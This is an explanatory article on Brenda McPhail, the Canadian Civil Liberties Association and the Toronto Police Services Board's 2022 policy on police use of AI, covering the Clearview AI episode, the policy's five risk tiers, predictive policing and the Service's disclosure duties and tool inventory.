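# Brenda McPhail on algorithmic policing and the Toronto Police Services Board's AI policy

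## How the Toronto policy came about and what part McPhail and the CCLA played

On 28 February 2022 the Toronto Police Services Board approved a policy on how the city's police may acquire and use artificial intelligence (AI). The Board is the civilian body that sets policy for the Toronto Police Service. It knew of no other police board in Canada with such a policy. The policy sorts AI tools into five tiers of risk, bans those in the top tier, and requires the chief of police to get the Board's approval before using tools in the next two.

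While drafting the policy, the Board's staff consulted the Canadian Civil Liberties Association (CCLA), a national rights organisation founded in 1964. Brenda McPhail was director of the CCLA's privacy, technology and surveillance program at the time. She has a doctorate from the University of Toronto's Faculty of Information, and her work at the CCLA supported court cases up to the Supreme Court of Canada. According to the Centre for Free Expression's biographical page, *Brenda McPhail*, she later directed executive education for a master's program in digital policy at McMaster University, then became Senior Technology & Policy Advisor to Ontario's Information and Privacy Commissioner. *Use of AI by Law Enforcement* (Fritsch, 2025) lists her, as advisor to the commissioner, as the author of a companion paper on the oversight of AI in criminal justice. The commissioner's office also commented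 on the draft Toronto policy, but McPhail was still at the CCLA, and those comments are not hers.

Algorithmic policing is police use of software that analyses data to forecast crime, identify people or guide decisions. Forecasting crime this way is called predictive policing. Place-based systems use correlations in old police records to estimate where and when crime may occur, and person-based systems estimate who may be involved. In *To Surveil and Predict*, a legal study of algorithmic policing in Canada, Robertson, Khoo and Song (2020) classed facial recognition, licence plate readers and social media monitoring separately as algorithmic surveillance, because such tools need not predict anything. Their main worry about forecasting was a feedback loop. If police have historically stopped and charged one community more than others, their records make its members look riskier, and software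 using those records directs still more police attention to them.

### The Board and the Service

Ontario's Police Services Act, on which the Board relied in 2022, required the chief to run the police service in accordance with the "objectives, priorities and policies" that the Board set. The Board, made up of elected politicians and appointed civilians, therefore writes high-level rules, and the chief carries them out and reports back. In *Trying to police the way cops use AI-based investigation tools*, the columnist Lorinc called this arrangement elegant on paper but said the parties often fail to honour it. Because of this arrangement, most of the AI policy consists of instructions to the chief, and the Board learns what officers are using mainly from the chief. The Board may therefore not find out about tools the chief doesn't know about.

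In March 2018 the Service bought a facial recognition system for $451,718 from the American arm of the Japanese company NEC. The system compares a picture of a suspect with the Service's own database of about 1.5 million arrest photographs. The public learned of it in May 2019, when Chief Mark Saunders reported on it to the Board. By then officers had run 2,591 searches. About 60% had produced possible matches, and about 80% of those matches had led the police to identify an offender. NOW Toronto compared the Board's "lackadaisical" handling of the system with its response to closed-circuit cameras almost a decade earlier, when the Board had held public meetings, written a policy that covered even the pilot project and required an independent evaluation.

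The Canadian Civil Liberties Association made a deputation to the Board that same month. It called facial recognition "carding by algorithm", after the Toronto police practice of stopping people who were not under arrest and recording their details, and asked for a moratorium until standards were in place. It described the technology as a mass, warrantless search of innocent people, like fingerprinting everyone at a downtown intersection in rush hour. This was a poor description of the NEC system, which did not scan crowds according to the chief's report, but it fit the technology some of his officers were using five months later much better.

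### Clearview AI in Toronto

Clearview AI, an American company, had copied about three billion photographs from public websites such as Facebook and Instagram. A user uploads a picture of a face and gets back a ranked list of possible matches, with the source of each.

The Toronto Police Service's *Clearview AI* (2020), an internal report dated 27 March 2020 and marked confidential, traces how the tool spread. In October 2019 the FBI and the US Department of Homeland Security demonstrated it at a meeting in the Netherlands on identifying victims of child exploitation. A Toronto detective tried it there on real cases and found it helped. Clearview gave her section a free trial, and by the end of the month officers in the intelligence branch's cyber unit were using it too. On 11 December she showed it to about 100 people at an internal conference for investigators of sex crimes, homicide and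 financial crime, and the number of Toronto accounts rose sharply. In all, 115 officers ran searches, uploading more than 2,800 images.

The Service never bought a Clearview licence or signed an agreement with the company. It had issued a request for proposals and carried out a privacy impact assessment for the NEC system, but did neither for Clearview, probably because the tool was free. Detectives consulted only the company and their own supervisors about its legality or accuracy, as CBC News' *Toronto police used Clearview AI facial recognition software in 84 investigations* later reported. They met Crown attorneys on 30 January 2020, after a *New York Times* investigation had made the company notorious. Saunders learned of the tool's use on 5 February and ordered his officers to stop that day. The Service informed the provincial privacy commissioner the same day. The Information and Privacy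 Commissioner of Ontario's *Statement on Toronto Police Service Use of Clearview AI Technology* noted that the office had already made clear it expected police to consult it beforehand. In January, the Service had denied using the tool. It publicly confirmed the use in mid-February, telling reporters that officers had been "informally testing" it, as CTV News' *Toronto police chief unaware officers have been using controversial facial recognition software* (2020) reported.

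"Testing" understated officers' use of Clearview, which extended to 84 criminal investigations. It advanced 25 of them and helped the police identify or locate four suspects, twelve victims and two witnesses. These benefits were real, particularly in child exploitation cases, but the objection is that the tool was unlawful. Four Canadian privacy commissioners found that Clearview had carried out mass surveillance and had broken privacy law by collecting Canadians' photographs without their knowledge or consent. McPhail made the same objection when the details emerged in December 2021. "When you're enforcing the law, your first obligation is to comply with it," she told CBC News, adding that this did not seem to have been officers' main concern as word of the tool spread. She was commenting on police conduct, not on the Board's AI policy, although a draft of the policy was already public.

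Nine officers opened Clearview or uploaded images to it after the chief's 5 February order to stop using it. The Toronto Police Service found no wilful disobedience, and some of the officers said they had not known of the order. On 6 March the chief's office issued a wider order forbidding the use of any artificial intelligence, except for processes that the Board and the Service had already approved. This was a sensible stopgap, but it did not set out how the Service was to get approval for anything new.

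### From the ban to a policy

Lorinc called the policy the direct result of public outrage over Clearview. The Board said it would have to make rules itself because no statute fully governed police use of AI in Ontario or in Canada as a whole, and the province had issued no comprehensive guidelines.

The two accounts are compatible, and the documents reflect the Clearview case in several places. The Toronto Police Services Board's consultation page, *Use of New Artificial Intelligence Technology Policy*, illustrated the highest tier of risk with facial recognition software that relied on illegally sourced data and could result in mass surveillance. The approved policy, *Use of Artificial Intelligence Technology* (2022), requires a risk assessment before the Service acquires a new AI tool, even if the tool is free, so it covers free trials. It also forbids officers to use new AI before they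 have approval and training, and requires the Service to teach all officers to recognise it, which would have made it harder for them to mistake Clearview for an ordinary search engine.

The Board's office and the Service's chief information officer began the drafting by working on a way to assess technologies by risk. Board staff then consulted the provincial privacy commissioner, the Ontario Human Rights Commission, the Law Commission of Ontario, the CCLA and academics. The draft released to the public, the Toronto Police Services Board's *Use of Artificial Intelligence Technology* (2021), is dated 8 November 2021.

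The Board received more than 40 submissions, many from private citizens. Others came from the Law Union of Ontario, the Toronto Police Accountability Coalition, the Service's own equity and human rights unit, the telecommunications company TELUS and Clearview AI. On 15 December, the Women's Legal Education and Action Fund (LEAF, 2021) sent one of the more substantial submissions jointly with researchers affiliated with the Citizen Lab, a University of Toronto group that investigates digital surveillance. They praised the Board for consulting and urged it to centre the policy on precaution, equality, privacy and accountability.

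The Board said the consultation led it to develop the guiding principles, define its terms better, improve the risk categories, give clearer guidance on public consultation and strengthen the monitoring of tools after their introduction. It also acknowledged that it had not acted on some of the recommendations. The resulting document had about 4,800 words and 21 operational provisions.

The Board has amended the policy once, on 11 January 2024, to narrow its deliberately broad definition of AI technology. The Service had by then searched its software for every application of AI, and the Toronto Police Services Board's *Police Board to hold Hybrid Public meeting on January 11, 2024* (2024) reported that the broad wording had caught nothing relevant that a narrower "core" definition would have missed, so dropping it would save work. In a letter the day before the meeting, the Information and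 Privacy Commissioner of Ontario (2024) described the effect as excluding technologies that call for a privacy assessment but turn out not to involve AI "as it is generally understood".

The commissioner did not ask the Board to keep the old wording, but warned that developers now add AI to existing software quickly and the people using it may not notice. The commissioner therefore said the Service should regularly re-examine tools it has classed as free of AI. This seems right, because the policy counts an existing product as new AI technology once AI features transform it, and that rule is of little use unless somebody notices the change. The Service's finding that the broad definition added nothing could only apply to the software it had at the time.

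### The CCLA's part in the record

There is little documentary evidence of the CCLA's role. According to the Board's archived page, staff consulted the CCLA and other bodies before the public phase, and the draft reflected their input. The page lists written responses from the human rights commission, the law commission and the privacy commissioner, but none from the CCLA, which is also missing from the list of public submissions. No CCLA statement on the policy appears to be on the public record. Presumably the association gave its views in conversation. McPhail ran the relevant program and may well have spoken for it, but the page doesn't name any individual or record what the CCLA asked for or whether it was satisfied with the result.

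McPhail also had a less direct connection to the policy through *To Surveil and Predict*, which the Citizen Lab and the University of Toronto's International Human Rights Program published in September 2020. Robertson and colleagues thank her as one of ten external reviewers, along with Noa Mendelsohn Aviv, who directed the CCLA's equality program. The Board later listed the study among the resources that had helped it develop the policy. As a reviewer, McPhail advised on the study but did not decide its conclusions, so it would be a mistake to treat them as hers.

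The study found that police in Vancouver and Saskatoon were already using or developing predictive tools. Toronto was less advanced. The Service had acquired technology that either included algorithmic policing functions or had served as a basis for predictive systems in other countries. The products the study examined came from Environics Analytics and IBM. VICE reported in its summary of the findings that the Service had been working with a data analytics firm since 2016 on models to identify high-crime areas, but was not using algorithms in policing at the time. The second claim can be true only of forecasting, because the Service had been running facial recognition searches since 2018, which the study counts as algorithmic policing.

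Robertson and colleagues had sent freedom of information requests to police forces across Canada, but many forces claimed privilege, produced no records or demanded very high fees. The researchers thought that other forces might be using algorithmic policing tools without the public's knowledge.

### Toronto as a model for other forces

McPhail's one known public remark on the policy itself came on 24 March 2022, less than a month after the Board approved it, when she testified for the CCLA before a House of Commons committee studying facial recognition. She spoke about the technology's threat to equality and other constitutional rights, and repeated the CCLA's call for a moratorium, particularly on police use, until there was legislation to govern it. Parm Bains, a member from British Columbia, reminded her that Vancouver's police chief had promised not to use facial recognition in investigations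 until a policy was in place, and asked whether anyone had put one forward.

McPhail did not know, but the House of Commons Standing Committee on Access to Information, Privacy and Ethics' *Evidence* (2022) records her saying that Toronto had recently passed what the CCLA believed to be the first such policy. She had heard through "the grapevine" that many other Canadian forces were waiting to see it before they wrote their own. She did not say whether the policy was good enough to copy. In answer to a further question, she described "a real crisis of accountability" in police use of these tools across Canada.

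The rumour was at least partly right, though other boards copied Toronto more slowly than her remark might suggest. The Durham Regional Police Service Board's *Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) took effect in October 2024, more than two and a half years after Toronto's policy, and the York Regional Police Service Board's *Artificial Intelligence Technology Policy* (2026) followed in February 2026. Both boards are Toronto's neighbours, but the timing alone does not prove that they borrowed from its policy. The clearest case is London, Ontario, whose policies draw on those of the York, Peel and Toronto boards, according to Global News. Ontario still had no provincial framework for AI in policing, so writing policy was left to each local board.

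## How the policy sorts police AI by risk, and where predictive policing falls

The policy sorts AI tools into five tiers of risk, and a tool's tier determines who decides whether the police may use it. The Toronto Police Services Board left the detailed assessment procedure to the chief, who can add to the criteria below but cannot drop any. Meeting one criterion is enough to put a tool in the Extreme, High or Moderate tier.

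| Tier | What puts a tool there | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Extreme | No qualified person confirms the output before anyone acts on it; it results in mass surveillance; it could slow an operator's reactions when lives are at risk; it is likely to cause harm or affect someone's rights, despite mitigation, because of bias or other flaws; it predicts whether a person or group will offend or reoffend; it uses historical contact data or records from regulated street checks; its data came from an illegal or unknown source | Ban |
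| High | Its data are poor, biased or of unknown quality; malicious actors could influence its training data; it links biometrics to personal information, as facial recognition does; it could help identify people for arrest, detention or questioning; it suggests where to put policing resources; it would be Moderate but lacks independent validation; nobody can fully explain its behaviour | Board approval |
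| Moderate | The person checking its output may struggle to spot bias or other failures; its training data come from the Service's existing data | Board approval |
| Low | None of the above applies, but it helps officers make administrative decisions about members of the public | Notice to the Board |
| Minimal | Everything else | No report |

High and Moderate Risk tools differ mainly after the Board approves them, when the Service must monitor a High Risk tool for twice as long and review it more often. The most important boundaries are therefore the one between Extreme and High Risk, because Extreme Risk tools are banned, and the one between Moderate and Low Risk, because the Service can adopt a Low Risk tool without asking the Board.

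The Toronto Police Services Board's consultation page gave software that transcribes body-camera recordings as an example of Low Risk, and software that translates the Service's website as an example of Minimal Risk. In *Submission to the Toronto Police Services Board*, which LEAF and the Citizen Lab supported, Thomasen, Dunn and Robertson (2021) objected to the Low Risk example. Transcription software can misquote people who speak vernacular English, particularly the vernacular of racially marginalised communities, and the transcript may become evidence about their encounter with the police.

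### What the Board changed after the consultation

The Toronto Police Services Board's November 2021 draft had five Extreme criteria and four High ones, while the approved policy has seven of each. The Board added the bans on predicting who will offend and on using contact data. It also added two High criteria, for tools that help identify people for arrest and for tools without independent validation, and moved tools that suggest how to allocate resources from Moderate to High. The draft had required only a human in the loop, but the approved policy requires that person to be "qualified" and accountable for the decision.

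The draft's ban on mass surveillance covered only "indiscriminate covert monitoring" of a population. As Thomasen and colleagues pointed out, this would have let the police monitor everyone openly, or monitor a selected part of the population in secret. Ontario's privacy commissioner, Kosseim (2021), also noted in *The Toronto Police Services Board’s Public Consultation* that the draft did not make clear which risk tier open surveillance would fall into. The Board removed the words "indiscriminate" and "covert" and extended the ban to analysing data that had been collected indiscriminately. It did not accept a proposal to treat mass collection of data as an Extreme Risk in itself.

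The Board adopted only part of what the submission asked for on independent validation. Thomasen and colleagues worried that the Service would judge a product by its maker's marketing. They wanted validation to be a condition of buying any tool, and wanted tools without it rated High or Extreme Risk wherever human rights might be at stake. Under the approved policy, a lack of validation changes only the tier of a Moderate tool, which moves up to High. Kate Robertson, who co-wrote the submission, told Lorinc after the vote that the Service still did not have to seek independent verification that a system was reliable, necessary and proportionate.

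The submission had more success with some smaller requests. The approved text bases the tiers on a tool's "potential to cause harm", as the submission recommended, and no longer uses "medium" and "moderate" interchangeably. But the Board did not add the two general risk factors that the submission took from the European Commission's proposed AI law: the imbalance of power between police and the community, and people's inability to opt out.

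The Public Interest Advocacy Centre (2021), an Ottawa group that campaigns for privacy protection, thought several of the draft's criteria were too lenient. It wanted a ban on tools whose data were biased or of poor or unknown quality, and saw no sense in banning biased systems while allowing systems that run on biased data. Allowing biased data can be reasonable, since developers can sometimes correct for a known bias and the policy does ban tools that remain likely to cause harm despite mitigation. But developers can't correct a fault they haven't found, so this reasoning doesn't cover data of unknown quality. The centre also wanted a ban on systems that nobody can fully explain, arguing that the chief could not describe such a system to the Board and the Board would have no basis for approving it. The Board left both kinds of tool in the High tier. The centre also wanted tools whose human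 checkers may have trouble spotting bias moved from Moderate to High, but the Board left them in Moderate.

The Board did grant one of the centre's requests in part. The centre called the phrase "allocation of resources" too vague, because it could cover decisions about which programs to fund, and asked the Board to move the criterion to High and limit it to changes that could cause harm or affect rights. The Board moved it and changed the phrase to "policing resources", which is only slightly clearer. The centre, following the European proposal, would have put tools for predicting offenders in the High tier, but the Board went further and banned them.

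The Public Interest Advocacy Centre also found the line between Low and Minimal unclear and suggested merging the two. The Board kept both, and one of its edits may have made the problem worse. The draft's Low tier covered tools that helped officers make "decisions" about the public, but the approved version covers only "administrative decisions". On a literal reading, a tool that helps with an operational decision and meets none of the higher criteria now falls to Minimal, where the Service does not have to report it. The Board presumably wanted to keep serious decisions out of the Low tier and did not mean to exempt them from reporting.

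### Predicting people and predicting places

The policy classifies predictive policing software differently depending on whether it assesses people or places. Software that ranks people by their likelihood of committing a shooting is Extreme Risk, regardless of how good its data is or how carefully officers use it. Software that helps commanders decide where to send patrols, by ranking city blocks by the likelihood of a shooting, is High Risk, and the Board may approve it.

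The ban on predictions about a "group of individuals" probably doesn't cover forecasts about a block, although someone could argue that these are forecasts about the people who live there. If it did, the criterion on policing resources would apply to few tools. That reading also conflicts with the Toronto Police Services Board's own example of a High Risk tool, an analytics system that recommends where to deploy units "to maximize crime suppression". On the same page, the Board classed a system for deploying officers to traffic as Medium Risk, although the draft put every tool that allocated resources in the High Risk tier. The approved wording doesn't distinguish between traffic and crime suppression, so both systems are now High Risk.

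Robertson told Lorinc that the policy seemed to ban the kind of commercial predictive software that was popular in cities like Los Angeles in the late 2010s. The policy does ban predictive products that score people. That ban doesn't cover products that only forecast where crime will happen, but they might fail another criterion, for example if the vendor refused to say where its data came from.

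The Board did not adopt the recommendation that mattered most for place-based prediction. Thomasen and colleagues wanted to ban any tool that uses historic police data to draw inferences that may lead to more police being deployed, because of the feedback loop that Robertson, Khoo and Song had described in 2020. The Board instead moved these tools from Moderate to High risk, which changed the oversight they get after approval but still allows the Board to approve them.

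The policy does ban tools that use historical contact data (the old carding records) by placing them in the Extreme tier, along with tools that use records from the street checks that the Board now regulates. The draft mentioned neither kind of data. In March 2022 Lorinc gave carding as an example of data that the Service could apparently still use to train software, so either he overlooked the clause or the Board added it later. Robertson's wider concern about reusing police data still applies, because arrests, charges and crime reports remain available, and training on the Service's existing data is by itself only a Moderate Risk.

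### A patrol tool, criterion by criterion

Suppose the Toronto Police Service wants a tool that learns from Toronto crime reports and recommends areas to patrol on each shift. (Its public list of tools, *Artificial Intelligence*, contains nothing like this.) A trained sergeant compares each recommendation with the underlying reports before sending anyone. Outside experts have validated the tool, the Service can explain how it works, and the assessors consider the reports sound.

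Most of the Extreme criteria clearly do not apply. The sergeant is a human in the loop. The tool plans shifts, so it will not slow anyone's reactions in an emergency. It makes no forecasts about particular people, uses no contact data, and runs on records the Service collected lawfully. It probably does not amount to mass surveillance, because police take crime reports one incident at a time, although a critic could say that a city's worth of reports covers a significant part of its population.

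The difficult criterion bans tools that are likely, despite mitigation, to cause harm or affect someone's rights because of bias or other flaws. Kosseim warned that crime statistics can start the feedback loop even when all names are removed, and that offences such as fraud and cyberattacks may get less attention as a result. How serious this is depends on where the crime reports come from. Residents report burglaries wherever they happen, whereas police discover many drug offences themselves in the places they patrol. An assessor who concluded that no safeguard would break the loop would have to class the tool as Extreme. But the assessor works for the Service, which wants the tool, and the policy does not specify how much evidence of harm is needed for that classification.

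If this test does not rule the tool out, it is High Risk because it suggests where to put policing resources. It also meets the Moderate criterion for using the Service's data, but that does not change its rating. Changing one fact at a time gives the following results.

| Change to the patrol tool | Tier | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| It also lists people likely to offend in each area | Extreme | It predicts offending by individuals |
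| Its training data include carding records | Extreme | It uses historical contact data |
| It dispatches cars without a sergeant's confirmation | Extreme | It has no human in the loop |
| Its vendor adds data and will not name the source | Extreme | Its data come from an unknown source |
| Nobody has validated it independently | High | It still allocates policing resources |
| The Service cannot fully explain its recommendations | High | It still allocates policing resources |
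| It directs traffic enforcement instead of crime patrols | High | It still allocates policing resources |
| It maps past crime but recommends nothing | Moderate | It still learns from the Service's data |
| It only maps past crime, and nobody has validated it | High | Missing validation moves a Moderate tool up |

A tool's risk tier depends on whom it makes predictions about, where its data came from and whether a person checks it. A validated, explainable patrol tool and an unvalidated, opaque one are both High Risk, because the tier does not account for how well a tool works. The Board would have to weigh that difference when it voted. Mapping is also hard to separate from recommending, because a sergeant can send patrols to the darkest parts of a map without any recommendation.

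Much also depends on the sergeant who reviews the recommendations. Kosseim warned that human review does not correct biased training data, and that people tend to defer to a computer because it seems more objective than their own judgement, a tendency known as automation bias. She wanted reviewers to have enough time, information and training to disagree with the system. The word "qualified" in the approved text partly addresses this, but a sergeant with ten minutes before a shift could meet the definition and still accept every recommendation.

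### McPhail's arguments applied to the tiers

Three arguments McPhail made about facial recognition to the House of Commons committee in March 2022 help to test this scheme. She did not apply them to Toronto's tiers, so the application here extends her testimony and is not her verdict on the policy.

McPhail (2022) argued in *Oral Submission to the Standing Committee* that the same function can carry different risks in different settings. Unlocking a phone with one's face may carry little risk, she said, but the Liberal Party's use of similar one-to-one matching to check voters in its candidate nominations was much riskier because a fault could affect a democratic process.

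The Toronto policy handles this fairly well. Several criteria concern what the police do with a tool, and an existing tool counts as new if the Service uses it for a novel purpose that may substantially change the data it collects or uses. The tiers are still coarse. Comparing a burglary suspect with arrest photographs would be High Risk, and so would picking one face out of a photograph of a demonstration, unless that use grew into mass surveillance. Yet the threat to free assembly is far greater in the second case. Kosseim also asked the Board to make the Service assess tools in combination. A patrol tool might send officers to a neighbourhood where their licence plate readers then generate more stops, and separate assessments of the two tools would miss the joint effect. The approved policy treats linking datasets for an AI tool as new AI technology, but does not otherwise require a cumulative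 assessment.

Her argument about accuracy is harder for the policy to address. Facial recognition often works less well on faces that are not white and male, and the usual remedy is to make it more accurate for everyone else. McPhail warned that a version that worked equally well on everyone "may become even more dangerous", because police already surveil the same groups disproportionately, and perfect identification would allow "more perfectly targeted discriminatory actions".

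Many of Toronto's criteria concern defects such as poor data, bias, missing validation and behaviour that nobody can explain. The policy defines bias as "systematically flawed output" and traces it to flaws in the design, the training data or the learning process. An accurate tool that police use unfairly has no such flaw. Kosseim, commenting on the draft, asked whether data that faithfully recorded an inequitable situation would count as flawed, and recommended defining bias by its outcome alone. The Board reworded the definition but kept the reference to causes.

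The criteria about use provide some protection, because greater accuracy would not lift the ban on predicting offenders or on mass surveillance, or take facial recognition or the patrol tool out of the High tier. An accurate tool in that tier still has to go to the Board, but its accuracy will probably count in its favour. For a patrol tool, measured accuracy could be misleading. If the Service tests forecasts against later police records, the extra patrols may lead to more recorded crime, which would make the forecasts look right. Thomasen and colleagues applied the same reasoning to the Toronto draft and concluded that crime-location software could worsen over-policing whether or not it was "accurate".

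The House of Commons Standing Committee on Access to Information, Privacy and Ethics also recorded McPhail saying that police were running facial recognition on "legacy databases" of mug shots with problems of bias and discrimination "that we have known about for a really long time". In Toronto's scheme, a tool is High Risk if assessors know or think its data are biased, but only Moderate if it uses the Service's existing data. If McPhail's point holds for police records generally, most tools trained on those records would belong in High, and the Moderate criterion would seldom determine a tool's rating. It would do so only when the Service considers its own records unbiased, which would be an awkward position for it to take. *Feedback on Artificial Intelligence Procedures*, a 2022 submission from Concordia and McGill, noted that the Service had recently apologised for years of systemic racism.

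The Toronto Police Service classes the NEC facial recognition system as High Risk. In its entry for the system, the Service says the risk is reduced partly because the photographs are lawfully obtained criminal records and the software matches on the image alone. These measures address the legality of the database and one source of error, but not McPhail's complaint about whose pictures are in the database.

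### The tiers in practice

The Public Interest Advocacy Centre wanted more precise criteria to reduce police discretion. It cited *Bridges*, a case that South Wales Police lost because the rules left officers too free to choose where and on whom to use facial recognition. Kosseim similarly objected that the draft gave only examples of each tier, not definitions. The examples mixed harms, faults in data, limits on oversight and particular uses, which she said would make it difficult to compare two products for the same job. She proposed ranking specific harms by severity and likelihood. The Board added criteria but continued to mix these categories.

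The Service's draft procedure of November 2022 had an internal committee determine risk. According to *Feedback on Artificial Intelligence Procedures*, only police personnel would sit on the committee, and they would decide whether to consult outside experts or affected communities. Another objection in the submission was that the committee would decide whether a tool was "sensitive" before the detailed impact assessment was done, even though it needed information from that assessment to decide.

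The published list gives some reason to share these worries. The Toronto Police Service puts its automated fingerprint system in the Low tier. The system compares prints from crime scenes with a database of known offenders and gives examiners a list of candidates. On a plain reading of the policy, it qualifies as High Risk because it links biometrics to personal information and could help identify people for arrest, either of which is enough for that rating. According to the entry, examiners check every result by hand, but so do the analysts who use the facial recognition system, which is in the High tier.

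Fingerprint matching is old and familiar, so the Service may have thought a High rating absurd. It also had a practical reason to avoid one. For any High or Moderate Risk tool that the Service already used before the policy, the chief must give the Board a plan to pause it within three months and seek approval to continue. A High rating would therefore have required a plan to pause the Service's computerised fingerprint searches.

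## What the police must disclose, and to whom

In March 2022, McPhail told the House of Commons Standing Committee on Access to Information, Privacy and Ethics that Canadian police were adopting algorithmic tools "quietly, under the radar", usually without telling the public when they bought a tool, wrote a policy for it or started using it. She called this secrecy a "real crisis of accountability". She had filed many access-to-information requests, mostly about facial recognition, and the committee recorded her comparing the experience to "pulling teeth". She was speaking about forces across Canada rather than Toronto's new policy, but her complaint is a fair test of that policy because much of it concerns who must tell whom, and when.

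### A High Risk tool from assessment to review

For a new High Risk tool, the policy that the Toronto Police Services Board approved requires the chief to assess the risk before seeking funding (including grants), acquiring the tool or signing an agreement to share it, whichever comes first. The chief must then report to the Board and get its approval before buying or using the tool. Since the report doesn't have to come before the funding request, the Service could apply for a grant before the Board or the public had heard of the tool.

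The chief's report has sixteen required parts. It must explain the operational need, the planned use, the reasons for the risk rating and why the Service wants to go ahead despite the risk. It must give the legal authority for collecting personal information, the source of the training data, the retention periods and the evidence that the tool is accurate. It also covers the vendor's record on security and ethics, the results of privacy assessments, possible effects on groups that human rights law protects, likely challenges to the evidence in court, the cost, and a plan to reduce the risks. Finally, the chief proposes indicators of whether the tool works and whether it has unintended effects.

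Artyushina, a critic whom Lorinc interviewed for Spacing, said the policy doesn't address why police need such tools. This is a little unfair, since the chief has to state a need and explain how the tool improves on current practice. But the Board can judge the chief's own justification only by the general principle that the benefit to law enforcement must outweigh the risks.

Consultation must come before the chief's report, which has to include feedback from the privacy commissioner, the Ministry of the Attorney General, independent experts, affected communities and the general public. A separate clause requires a public engagement strategy before deployment, on a scale that fits the risk. The Public Interest Advocacy Centre (PIAC) called this clause nebulous in the draft policy, and complained that the draft didn't specify how much of the chief's report the public would see. The approved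 policy requires the Board to consider the report at a public meeting and the Service to post it online, minus anything confidential. But the engagement clause is still vague, with no minimum period or form of consultation.

The Board can then seek an independent review, ask for more analysis, allow a pilot on set terms, or approve the tool with extra conditions. The policy doesn't list refusal as an option, but the Board can refuse by withholding approval.

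After approval, the chief tracks the indicators until 24 months after full deployment, and reports to the Board within 15 months of full deployment and again within 27. These reports cover performance, legal compliance, concerns from the public and from officers, and the results of a new public consultation. The Board decides each time whether the Service may keep using the tool. A long pilot before full deployment would postpone these deadlines.

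The public may hear little after the 27-month report. Every two years, the chief must review the tool's quality and whether it is still needed, but does not have to report or publish the result. A separate check, at least every five years, leads to a report only if officers have put the tool to a substantially new use. The Board could demand more, but it would have to do so on its own initiative.

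The duties are lighter in the lower tiers.

| Duty | High | Moderate | Low | Minimal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before use | Report and Board approval | Report and Board approval | Notice to the Board, with reasons for the rating | None |
| Monitoring after full deployment | 24 months | 12 months | None | None |
| Reports after full deployment | Within 15 and 27 months | Within 15 months | None | None |
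| Public consultation after deployment | Yes | No | No | No |
| Review of quality and need | Every 2 years | Every 5 years | None | None |
| Check for new uses | Every 5 years | Every 5 years | Every 5 years | None |
| Public list | Full entry, with the chief's reports | Full entry, with the chief's reports | Name, maker and short description | Not listed |

### The public, the Board and the courts

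The Service must keep a list of its AI tools on its website. For a High or Moderate Risk tool, the entry must give the name and maker, the purpose, how and when the Service uses it, what information it collects, and every report the chief has made to the Board about it. Those reports include the results of privacy assessments, so posting them would largely meet Kosseim's 2021 request that impact assessments, or at least summaries, be published. She also wanted the Service to record what human reviewers saw and what they did when they overrode a system. The policy requires audits but does not mention such records.

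The public gets less information about Low Risk tools than the Toronto Police Services Board first promised. During the consultation, the Board told residents they would learn why the Service had rated a tool Low. Under the approved policy, that explanation goes to the Board, and the public list has to include only each tool's name, its maker and a brief description.

Minimal Risk tools are not on the list. The Board described them in 2021 as tools for internal use that make no decisions about the public, and the public does not need a register of tools such as spell-checkers. But the police assign the risk ratings, and the Board cannot question a Minimal rating because it is not told about it. For a Low rating, the Board gets a notice with reasons, which it can question.

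The Toronto Police Service Board's *Concerns pertaining to Artificial Intelligence technologies used by the Service* provides a web form that residents can use to challenge a tool's risk rating. If a concern suggests that the Service has rated a tool too low, the Board's executive director must report it to the Board at the earliest opportunity. Concerns about a High or Moderate Risk tool go into a summary attached to the chief's next required report, and the rest go into an annual summary. Residents can also use the form to raise concerns about a Minimal Risk tool, but they would first have to find out that it existed.

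The chief can also put information in a confidential attachment if the law allows it to stay secret. Board members still see the attachment, but this could keep a vendor's test results from the outside experts best able to criticise them. Anyone who thought the Service had withheld too much would have to file an access request, the process McPhail complained about.

If a decision made with AI may lead to charges, the police must tell the Crown about the tool's possible influence. The chief must also have a strategy for warning the Crown about tools that need a judge's authorisation or may affect criminal proceedings. The Crown must generally give relevant material to the defence, so an accused person has a reasonable chance of learning that software helped to identify them, but someone whom officers question and release after a false match does not. McPhail told the committee that she knew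 of no Canadian case in which a false match had harmed an innocent person, and attributed this partly to police caution. She may be right about that, but a case that never reached court would be very hard to find.

### Tools the police already had

The policy also covers tools the Service was using before February 2022. The chief had to start identifying them immediately, analyse their risks by December 2024 and report a summary to the Board. If one turned out to be Extreme Risk, the chief had to stop its use at once and assess the harm it might have done to people and to criminal cases. For a High or Moderate Risk tool, the chief needed a plan to pause it, evaluate it, reduce its risks and seek approval.

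The 24 months of monitoring and the two follow-up reports apply only to new tools. Dubi Kanengisser, a Board official, told Parliament that anything using facial recognition would need "considerable reviews in advance" and at least two years of follow-up, according to openparliament.ca. This is true of new purchases, but the NEC system predates the policy and has no such automatic follow-up, although the Board could require it as a condition of approval.

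### The inventory and the list

The Service finished its inventory almost a year early. According to the Toronto Police Services Board, Kanengisser, by then its executive director, presented the results in January 2024. Of the five systems in the inventory, the Service rated NEC's facial recognition High and the other four Low: the fingerprint system, licence plate readers for patrol cars and for parking enforcement, and BriefCam, which searches long video recordings for objects or licence plates.

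Kosseim disputed all four Low ratings in the Information and Privacy Commissioner of Ontario's *Update on the Implementation of the Board's Policy* (2024), a letter to the Board's chair. She wrote that none of the tools could reasonably be called low risk under the Board's own policy, because each could help identify people for arrest, detention or questioning. She asked the Board to require the Service to re-rate the tools as High or evaluate them again. Her case is weakest for the parking reader, which looks for licence plates rather than people, but a match with a stolen car can easily lead officers to question the driver.

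The Toronto Police Service still lists all four as Low Risk, with the patrol-car reader in a pilot and BriefCam in testing. A High rating would have required Board approval and much more detailed public entries. The Service is also testing a newer tool that it lists as Low Risk, an automated system that questions callers to the non-emergency line and decides whether they need an operator. The Service says the system does not answer 911 calls and will transfer any emergency it detects. But someone who calls the non-emergency line by mistake in an emergency would still reach the software first, and the policy bans tools that could slow an operator's reactions when lives are at risk. The Service does not explain the Low rating in the entry.

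The list can leave out a lot, as the facial recognition system shows. In the Ontario Human Rights Commission's *Approval of high-risk technologies under the Toronto Police Services Board's Policy* (2024), Chief Commissioner Patricia DeGuire wrote that she knew of no public assessment of the system and no planned pause, though the policy required an evaluation and a plan to pause. She could not tell whether the January update was meant to be the required report. Kosseim urged the Board to consider her office's forthcoming guidance on mug-shot databases before finishing its review. In that guidance, her office told police to publish a privacy assessment or a summary of one.

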